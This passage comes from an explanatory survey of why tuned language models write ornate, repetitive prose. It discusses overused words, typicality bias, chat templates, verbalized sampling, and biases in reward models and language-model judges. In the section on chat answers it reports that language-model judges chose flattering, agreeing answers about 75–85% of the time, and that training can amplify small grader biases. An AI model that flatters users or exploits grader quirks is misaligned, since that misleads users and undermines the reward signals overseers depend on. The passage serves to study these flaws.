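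This traces the overuse to post-training but cannot separate the effects of DPO from those of SFT, because the Instruct version had been through both. Juzek and Ward set SFT aside because nobody had shown that it causes overused words, but the OLMo 3 results make it harder to assume that it doesn't.

Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer the overused words. The Instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by how many of the overused words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. They then chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract, about equal in length. Companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so they recruited 400 people from such countries, 90% of them in Africa. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favored the version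 with more of the overused words.

A preference that small could still matter. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% chance of winning corresponds to a difference in score of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the ratio of the favored version to the other by *e*^0.96, or about 2.6. "Underscore" became 29 times as frequent, an increase the same preference would produce if β were about 0.03. The raters' taste could therefore explain part of the increase or, with a weak enough penalty, all of it.

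The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the test that gives *p* < 0.01 treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, estimates the preference at 0.524. Its reported *z* of 33.2 compares that estimate with zero instead of 0.5, the value expected if participants had no preference. Comparing it with 0.5 and keeping the same standard error gives a *z* of about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

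"Nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. It has the largest increase on the list, yet raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have learned to recognize "nuanced" as a chatbot word by 2025. The researchers had already removed every version that contained any of 21 notorious words to avoid this reaction, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about "delve".

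### A bonus for familiar text

Raters could also narrow a model's prose without liking any particular word. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the finding in psychology that people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this when they compare answers, a typical answer gets a bonus that has nothing to do with its quality. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that the pretrained model gives it, and write the reward as

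$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where *r*_true is the real quality of answer *y* and α is the strength of the taste for the familiar. (A further noise term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out.)

Putting this biased reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\; e^{\,(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

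The last factor is the same as π_ref(*y*) raised to the power α/β, because *e*^(*c* log *p*) equals *p*^*c*. It combines with the first factor:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Without the bias, γ is 1, and equally good answers keep the proportions they had before training. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which shifts probability toward whichever of those answers were already more likely.

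Suppose that two phrasings are equally good and that the model starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31. If α is four times β, the power is 5, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. This happens even though the reward model has learned exactly what the raters like. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that more preference data would not help, because the raters' taste is not an artifact of the sample.

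*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, the one to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α is 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07.

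With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 seems to give a power of 6.7, which would be drastic. But the units don't match. The formula multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over all its tokens, while the estimate comes from the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, the measured bonus is only 0.57/200 for each unit of the whole answer's log-probability, and the power is

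$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{0.57}{200 \times 0.1} \approx 1.03$$

At that power, the 0.6 in the example rises to 0.603. A joke of 20 tokens would have a power of about 1.29, which would raise the 0.6 to 0.63. A smaller β would strengthen the effect, but on these numbers, typicality bias affects one-line jokes much more than long stories.

α may also measure more than familiarity. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a pretrained model may well assign a lower probability to a muddled one. In that case, part of the estimated bias is a reasonable preference for better writing. HelpSteer consists of answers to assistant-style requests, so it provides only indirect evidence about taste in fiction.

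### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt. In their example, they ask a model five times for a joke about coffee, and it tells the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. They then ask for five jokes in one reply, each with its probability. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution has to contain several different jokes.

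They tested it on poems, stories and jokes. The diversity scores below are averages over the models tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers, no probabilities | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The method produces answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary single requests. But a plain request for five answers achieves 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human readers found the stories from the plain list barely more varied than those from single requests. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for the plain list and 3.06 with probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rating of the stories' quality fell slightly, from 59.3 to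 56.5.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for many answers with their probabilities had no consistent advantage over asking for the answers alone. On simple questions with many valid answers, asking for probabilities reduced the share of answers GPT-4o covered from 92.8% to 87.2%, with up to 100 answers per question. A small Llama model improved slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. These questions are very different from story writing, where asking for probabilities seems to help more.

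The method's success shows that some variety survives tuning. With Tülu 3 70B, *Verbalized Sampling* reports a diversity of 22.5 for the pretrained model and 5.3 after DPO, and the new prompt brings it back to about 15. This does not prove that typicality bias caused the loss, since asking for five answers should help whatever the cause. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made when the model is used cannot fix the loss on their own, but they tested only one, switching off the Think model's written reasoning. That barely affected variety, although stories became slightly more diverse.

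### What the chat format does

Chat models receive their prompts inside a template, a fixed set of markers, normally hidden from users, that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small open models the same instructions with and without the template. Answers were more diverse without it in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 that involved stories. On one set of story prompts, removing the template increased diversity by 18% to 37%, depending on the model.

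The exact markers in the chat template matter less than its conversational format. With meaningless markers, or the plain words "user" and "assistant", the answers were still less varied than with a bare instruction. Telling a Llama model to be creative while keeping the template raised its diversity score on those story prompts only from 0.329 to 0.343, while removing the template raised it to 0.477. Raising the temperature also increased diversity less with the template than without it.

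The format probably calls up the assistant's style because the model learned that style from examples in the same format. The effect doesn't depend on a grader, since the template also reduced variety in stories by Tulu-3-8B-SFT, one of the five models, which had been through SFT but no preference training.

Some of the extra variety may come from answers that ignore the request in different ways. When Yun and colleagues trained a Llama model with the template and then removed it, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But a version they trained on the same examples without any template also scored 0.31, and its stories had a diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the version trained and used with the template. In this small model, at least, much of the lost variety was avoidable.

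### Narrowing without a faulty grader

A model can therefore lose variety even when no reward model or judge has made a mistake, and a more accurate grader would not prevent this. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from two teachers narrows the model's prose, and so does training with a reward model that has accurately learned the raters' preference for familiar writing.

But a preference for familiar text only strengthens what a model already favors. It could make Elara the usual heroine if she was already the most common one before preference training. It is a poor explanation for "nuanced", which the pretrained Llama model hardly used, because favoring probable words should make rare words rarer. It should also make prose plainer. A jar of someone's laughter is an improbable phrase in ordinary text, so raters who preferred the familiar would have trained it out. The ornate images must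 have come either from the examples that the model imitated or from graders that reward ornament.

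## What reward models and language-model judges reward in prose

The most direct way to find out whether a grader rewards ornament is to change only one feature of a text and compare the grades. Comparing two separate stories is less useful because the more ornate one may also have the better plot. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University, used altered texts to test OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

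### Nonsense that sounds literary

Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He asked the models to rate increasingly far-fetched versions of this text out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times. The versions used words from several categories, including the body, film noir atmosphere, and technical jargon. The most extreme ones made almost no sense. One included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum. Photons whispering prayers". The Star reports that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on.

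"Eschaton" is a theological term for the end of the world, which cannot form a pool. The line gives a physical form to something that has none, as does the ornate model fiction that Astral Codex Ten quotes. If a developer used ratings like these as rewards, training would make such lines more common.

Part of the increase is to be expected, since most readers would probably rate a version with some atmosphere above three flat sentences as literary prose. It is more surprising that the ratings stayed high after the text stopped making sense. The Star gives no scores, so its account shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

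Adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' rating of it, so the steady gain in ratings seems to be specific to literary quality. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his exact test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspects that OpenAI had trained the model to recognize them. If so, the training didn't remove the preference for nonsense, since GPT-5.4 still rated it highly.

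Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who took no part in the research, agreed that such phrases can bypass a model's judgment, but doubted that people are very different. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) offers some support for his doubt. It defines kitsch as art that never challenges its audience and always delivers the expected emotion. Readers who understood the word this way found model-written stories kitschier than human ones, yet almost all readers enjoyed the model stories more. In one group, readers preferred the model's story 80% of the time when they thought it was the kitschier of the two, and 52% of the time when they thought the human story was kitschier.

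People evidently reward some surface qualities too. But kitsch is easy to read, unlike "Photons whispering prayers", so people's weakness for it may be different from the one Heilig found. A proper test of Shevlin's suggestion would require people to rate Heilig's own texts.

### Famous passages made worse

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) started with admired prose and made it worse. The main judge was DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Moëll first had R1 rate 30 texts from six levels of prestige, from novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf to anonymous forum posts. R1 placed 24 of them at the right level. In its reasoning, R1 praised deliberate craft, depth, a distinctive voice and precise vocabulary. It gave competent news reports only about 6 out of 10.

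To check whether these qualities actually affected the scores, Moëll rewrote five famous passages in six ways each. In the version of Morrison's *Beloved* with simpler vocabulary, for example, "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom" became "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger". The table shows the average drop in score, out of 10, for each change. The R1 figures come from five runs, and the figures for QwQ-32B, a model from another family, come from one.

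| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| No imagery or sensory detail | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral, generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simple or fragmented sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Vocabulary made the least difference to the scores, although R1's reasoning often included praise for it. Reading a judge's comments is therefore a poor way to find out what would change its grades.

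Removing imagery lowered scores only slightly, which seems at odds with Heilig's result, in which strange imagery earned points. R1 may have recognized the books. In the first experiment, it named the author or the work for four of the five novels. Those four averaged 9.5, while James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, which it didn't name, got 8. Recognizing a famous author or book could keep a passage's score high when only its metaphors are removed.

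Moëll tried to measure this with new passages in the styles of the same five novelists. Over five runs, the new passages averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3, but some of that gap may reflect quality, since a researcher's imitation of Morrison is likely to be worse than Morrison's own writing. Haverals and Martin's *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025) provides cleaner evidence that reputation matters. They had 556 people and 13 models rate passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and GPT-4's versions of them. Labels stating who had written a passage shifted both groups' ratings, but shifted the models' ratings more. Recognition cannot fully explain R1's scores, though, because the passages still lost more than half their points when Moëll made all the changes at once.

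Sentence structure may help reconcile the two experiments. Heilig's plain text is three short, simple sentences, the form that lowered R1's ratings of the famous passages by two to three points. The nonsense text has a much longer sentence with a trailing "pooling" clause. Some of its higher rating could therefore come from its sentence structure rather than from words like "eschaton". Testing a version with the exotic words in short sentences would help separate the effects of structure and vocabulary.

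The effect of each feature varied by author. Rewriting Woolf in a neutral voice lowered the score by 5.7 points, but doing the same to George Orwell lowered it by only 0.4. The test used five passages and one evaluation prompt, so the averages in the table depend heavily on which authors Moëll chose. No human readers rated the altered versions, so the lower scores could reflect sound judgment, such as a preference for Woolf over a flat paraphrase.

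### Length, lists and jargon in chat answers

R1 and GPT-5 are general-purpose models used as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested reward models, whose scores are used directly in training, and compared both kinds of grader with people. The comparison covered five features of chat answers: length, lists, jargon, vagueness, and flattering agreement with the user.

Asking a model to add jargon to an answer may change other things too. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite each answer to strengthen a feature such as jargon, then rewrite that version to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Because both versions were rewritten by a model, any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel out. The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The automated graders were four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data,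 and three commercial models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. In one sample jargon pair, the plain answer was that exercise helps maintain a healthy blood pressure and body weight, and the other was that physical activity facilitates "hemodynamic homeostasis". The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

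The reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, their strongest preference for any feature. People liked lists about as much, so a strong preference for a surface feature is not always a grading error.

The preference for jargon may have come from the raters' choices in the Skywork data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This corresponds to a score difference of about 0.18 in the Bradley-Terry model. If a reward model learned exactly this preference and two answers differed only in jargon, it would always give the one with jargon the higher score, even though raters favored such answers only slightly.

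Training can then enlarge the difference. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the jargon version would become about six times as common relative to the plain one. People's preferences don't seem to justify this increase, since they liked jargon less in the controlled pairs than in the Skywork data. The reward models probably learned to reward jargon because it often comes with real expertise in ordinary answers.

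Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward models with extra training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, because the reward models had already favored those no more than people did, and the extra training made them favor them less than people do.

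The study shows that reward models can reward difficult vocabulary that readers don't want, including technical jargon, which was also one of Heilig's categories. None of these answers were fiction, so the study can't show that the models would also reward a literary image like "a cathedral of salt".

Not all graders have the same tastes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. After the exclusion of two judges that depended too much on the order of the answers, any two judges that preferred different answers overall still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons on average. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home-workout plan was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent answers about insight rated the first more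 insightful.

The judges differed in how much weight they gave each attribute, which Cao and colleagues estimated from each judge's overall choices. The weights of two different judges had an average correlation of 0.61, whereas estimates for the same judge from two halves of the data correlated at more than 0.9. The judges' preferences therefore overlap enough for graders at different companies to encourage some of the same tics, but one judge's results only roughly predict another's.

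### Machine-written and predictable stories

A judge might favor model-written prose in general, rather than any one feature of it. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 that five recent models had written, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and one open language-model judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written each one. The table gives the average scores for five of the qualities.

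| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the model stories significantly higher than the human stories on all 11 qualities, while the readers did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. But statistical significance is misleading here, because the judge's gap for creativity (0.10) is about the same as the readers' (0.11). The judge's gap is significant only because it gave a 5 to every model story and nearly every human story, which leaves almost no random variation. Its main fault on creativity is that it barely distinguishes between stories, although a scale with more room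 at the top might have revealed a larger gap. The judge's preference for model stories is clear on novelty, where its gap is 0.70 and the readers' is 0.15.

This comparison doesn't show what earned the extra points. The Reddit stories and the model stories answered different prompts, and the amateur stories may contain grammatical mistakes that affect a judge's scores more than a casual reader's. Elaboration may have contributed, because the judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and didn't correlate with its surprise scores. Readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise.

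Tutone and colleagues examined whether the judge gave higher scores to predictable stories. They measured predictability by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave each token, so a low perplexity means a predictable text. The judge's scores for all 11 qualities tended to fall as perplexity rose, most clearly for novelty and originality, and the stories it rated most original were, on average, among the most predictable.

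That correlation may partly reflect the preference for model stories, since model prose is usually easier to predict than human prose. Readers also tended slightly to give higher effectiveness scores to stories with lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.23 between the two measures.

An earlier paper, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), tried to explain why models rate their own answers highly. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini's summary, it found that judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, no matter who had written it. On this account, a model seems to favor its own writing only because it can predict that writing most easily.

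### Whether post-training gives judges a taste for predictable stories

If post-training made a model's prose more predictable and also taught the model to reward predictable prose, models used as judges would keep approving such prose and would not reward a model that learned to write more originally. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Each version of the models wrote stories and judged them.

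The seven versions wrote 1,389 very short stories in response to ten prompts. To measure how predictable each family's stories were, the researchers scored them with the other family's pretrained model. For OLMo-2, average surprisal per token was 9.2% lower after SFT and 7.0% lower after DPO than in the pretrained model's stories. For Zephyr, the reductions were 24.9% and 24.0%. Zephyr's drop after SFT, from 2.105 to 1.581, means that the typical probability of each token rose from about 12% to 21%.

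As judges, the models compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Pretrained models can't follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They showed each judge two stories and an unfinished sentence stating which was better, and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Averaging over both orders of the stories removed any preference for one position. They then fitted this formula to the results:

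$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

Here *p*_x is the probability that the judge picks story *x* over story *y*, *s* is a story's average surprise per token, and ℓ is its length. *b* measures how strongly the judge prefers predictable stories when length is held fixed. In the pairs that OLMo-2 judged, the two stories' surprise typically differed by 0.40. If *b* is −0.057, the judge picks a story whose surprise is lower by that amount about 2.3 percentage points more often than it otherwise would.

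The second column of the table gives *b* for each judge. The last two columns show how often each judge picked a real story over the same words in random order when asked for the "better" or the "more creative" one. This comparison checked whether the judges could do the task at all.

| Judge | *b*, "better" | Picks real story, "better" | Picks real story, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretrained | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
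| OLMo-2, after SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, pretrained | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

If post-training taught judges to favor predictable stories, *b* would become clearly more negative down each half of the table. For OLMo-2 it goes from −0.057 to −0.069, which changes the picks in a typical pair by about half a percentage point. For Zephyr it moves the other way. Any preference OLMo-2 has for predictable stories was mostly there before post-training.

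Ten prompts leave a lot of uncertainty, so the researchers also calculated the largest increase consistent with the data. It is 2.7 percentage points for a typical pair and about 5 for the pairs that differ most in predictability. Training could still exploit a bias that small, just as it could exploit the raters' 52.4% preference for overused words. The experiment therefore makes a strong shift in taste unlikely, but it does not show that judges are neutral enough to be safe as a source of rewards.

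Each pair compares stories from two different stages of training, and stories from later stages are more predictable but may also be better. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the formula, on the pairs without very short stories, OLMo-2's *b* changed from negative to slightly positive after DPO. They therefore claim only that they found no growing preference for predictable stories. Each judge read only the other family's stories, so the study does not test whether models favor their own.

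A better experiment would use pairs from one model that differ in predictability but not in quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways to make such pairs with the final Zephyr model, and none worked. First they asked it for stories it would write with a probability below 10%, an instruction much like those in verbalized sampling. The results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories. The researchers suspect the model used apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be predictable to another model in an unusual story.

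Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable but also damaged them. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", yet a character wonders how it can be missing from the map. The third method was to pick the least predictable of the ordinary stories, and some of those also contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them.

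This casts doubt on the correlations that Tutone and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues found. A judge that gives low scores to unpredictable text may be penalizing it for making less sense, as a careful reader would. Eight pairs from one small model aren't enough to confirm this, and stronger models or human authors can surely write stories that are both surprising and coherent. But any study of judges' preference for predictable text needs to show that its unpredictable texts are good.

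### "More creative", length and position

The scrambled stories in the last column of the table exposed a much larger problem. Both pretrained models nearly always picked the real story as more creative, but every post-trained version failed. Most of them usually answered "A" regardless of which story came first. Zephyr after SFT chose the scrambled story 87% of the time, with high confidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", which would favor a story with its words in random order.

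This resembles Heilig's result, since both judges gave nonsense a high mark for a literary virtue. However, asking which story was "better" fixed the problem in the small models. The question was originally worded "more better", but the two SFT models also passed when the grammar was corrected. GPT-5's weakness seems harder to fix, since Heilig asked about quality and still got high ratings for nonsense. The two tests are not quite equivalent, though, because scrambled words have no grammar, while "Photons whispering prayers" could pass for a line of modern poetry.

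Post-training also changed how much length mattered. The effects below, calculated from *c* in the formula, are in percentage points for a story twice as long as its rival.

| Judge | "More creative", pretrained | "More creative", final | "Better", pretrained | "Better", final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | +0.3 | +7.5 | −4.8 | −11.0 |
| Zephyr | +8.4 | +14.0 | +4.9 | +12.1 |

Three of the four comparisons show a growing preference for long stories. In the fourth, OLMo-2 already preferred short stories before post-training, and that preference became stronger. The researchers cut off every story at 220 tokens, so the longest ones often ended mid-sentence, and OLMo-2's judges may have penalized the missing endings rather than the length. Either way, the changes in length preference, in both directions, are many times larger than the change in preference for predictability.

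The order of the stories mattered even more. When asked which of two stories was more creative, the final OLMo-2 model changed the probability it gave the same story by an average of 37 points when the stories swapped places, compared with 15 points for the pretrained model. For Zephyr, the average change rose from 15 to 21 points. Judging every pair in both orders easily removes this bias. The bias can hide differences in quality, but it cannot by itself create a tic because it doesn't reward any feature of the prose.

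Both families are small by 2026 standards, and nobody has run the same test on the much larger models that companies use as judges. Those models might well pass the scrambled-text check, but GPT-5.4 gave high marks to nonsense, which is a reason not to assume they would.

### Ornament and predictability

A grader that rewards ornament would often have to penalize predictability, and vice versa, because ornate phrases like "Photons whispering prayers" are very improbable in ordinary text. The two qualities are easy to confuse because tuned models produce prose that is both ornate and repetitive.

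The evidence that graders prefer ornate prose is stronger than the evidence that they prefer predictable prose because it comes from changing the text, but it covers only certain graders. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored ornate wording higher even when it made no sense, and the reward models trained on Skywork favored jargon in chat answers. R1 and QwQ gave much more weight to complex sentences and a distinctive voice than to imagery. The evidence on predictability is correlational, and differences in quality might explain it. OLMo-2 leaned slightly toward predictable text, and Zephyr showed no lean. Human raters' typicality bias toward familiar text may still be a cause of repetitive prose, but these two small judges did not clearly acquire that bias.

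The two tastes could still coincide in a tuned model. Phrases like "a jar of laughter" are predictable to a model that has learned to write them in every story, even if they are surprising to a model that has seldom seen them. Nik Khah and Bahreini's measurements fit this idea. Between SFT and DPO, both families' stories became slightly harder for the outside model to predict, but easier for the family's own final model to predict relative to its pretrained version. For OLMo-2, that difference in surprise went from −0.12 to −0.57 per token. Preference training seems to have taught these models habits of their own that the outside model did not predict well. The researchers measured only how surprising the stories were, so it is unknown whether these habits included ornate images.

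## How machine judges compare with ordinary and expert readers

A machine judge that gives ornate prose high scores is wrong only if the readers whose taste it should follow dislike that prose. Those readers could be the general public or professional writers and critics. The choice matters because the two groups often disagree about the same text.

### Votes on Reddit stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests machine judges against the public's taste. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and other users upvote the ones they like. Each test item is a pair of stories written for the same prompt, and a judge is right if it picks the one with more upvotes. The dataset has 2,480 test pairs and 43,827 pairs of older stories for training reward models.

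Raw vote counts depend on more than the quality of the writing. A story posted earlier has more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story had won. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with nearly equal counts. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this last step usually preferred the longer story.

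The best of ten off-the-shelf judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the pairs. Two small open models agreed on only 58% and 60%. Reward models trained on the older pairs reached 78%, although they were far smaller than Claude.

Other tests of judges have given much lower figures. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a ByteDance study, uses 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched in length, correctness and factual accuracy. Standard reward models agreed with people's preferences on 52.7% of pairs and language-model judges on 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Reward models that reason in writing before they decide reached 81.8%. In LitBench, reasoning first lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%, possibly because Fein and colleagues trained their models on reasoning that GPT-4.1 had written.

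Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to find out what voters reward. The winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. A simple program predicted 61% of the votes from 32 features of the stories. Characters' private thoughts and witty dialogue counted in a story's favor, while long explanations of an invented world and abrupt turns from despair to hope counted against it. Such turns resemble the sudden consolation common in model fiction, so Reddit's voters dislike some of what models overuse.

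Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes also reflect an author's reputation and the time of posting. A bigger limitation for studying tics is that the benchmark consists of stories written by people, so the votes don't measure how readers react to a model's repeated habits.

The researchers also tested their reward model on machine prose. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the story the reward model ranked first with the one it ranked last. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. That is a weak result for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64, so either the stories were very similar or the preferences the model learned from Reddit transfer poorly to machine prose.

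### Ordinary readers and experts

The best-known evidence that the public likes machine writing comes from poetry. Porter and Machery (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, for their study *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and did slightly worse than chance at guessing which were ChatGPT's. In the second, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Participants who didn't know who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher than the human poets', according to a Nature Asia press release.

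The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) that the fifty machine poems contain hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase. One imitation of Allen Ginsberg calls art a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope". Most of the machine poems are in four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. A rule based only on stanza and rhyme would correctly sort about 88% of the human and machine poems, so the participants could have told them apart if they had known what to look for. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, though the more experienced ones did no better.

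Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation for the ratings, that the machine poems were easier to understand. Davis considers it reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem, and suspects that more accessible poets, such as Longfellow or Frost, would have done better against ChatGPT. The gap between popular and expert taste is much older than AI. In 1929, the critic I. A. Richards published students' comments on poems they had read without the authors' names. One student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

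*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides a more direct comparison, because expert and general readers judged the same prose. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from graduate programs in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 famous authors, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions. The experts, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and model passages without knowing who had written each one.

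The experts judged the model's passage better written just over a quarter of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the time. (These shares are converted from the published odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82.) The general readers also agreed with one another less than the experts did, scoring 0.08 against the experts' 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The public's preference for the models is therefore slight, and individual tastes vary widely.

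General and expert readers also gave different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a similar division in five older datasets with 101 readers. They trained a small program to predict each reader's choices from 17 measurable features of the texts, then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. One group, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to variety of theme, sentence rhythm and changes in emotion.

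Business students in one dataset preferred machine-written film synopses 58% of the time, while experts in another preferred machine stories only 2% of the time. The gap exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the students compared a small model with average writers and the experts compared larger models with stories from *The New Yorker*. The synopses the students favored tended to be easier to read than the human ones, despite having longer, more complex sentences. DeepSeek R1 scored famous passages lower when Moëll broke up their sentences, so it and the students may share at least a preference for longer sentences.

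In 2026, critics alleged that AI had written several prize-winning stories, which would mean that expert juries had admired machine prose. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge finds the allegations convincing, but they rest largely on detection software. The writers have denied them, and one foundation's review cleared its winners.

### Reward models trained on different readers

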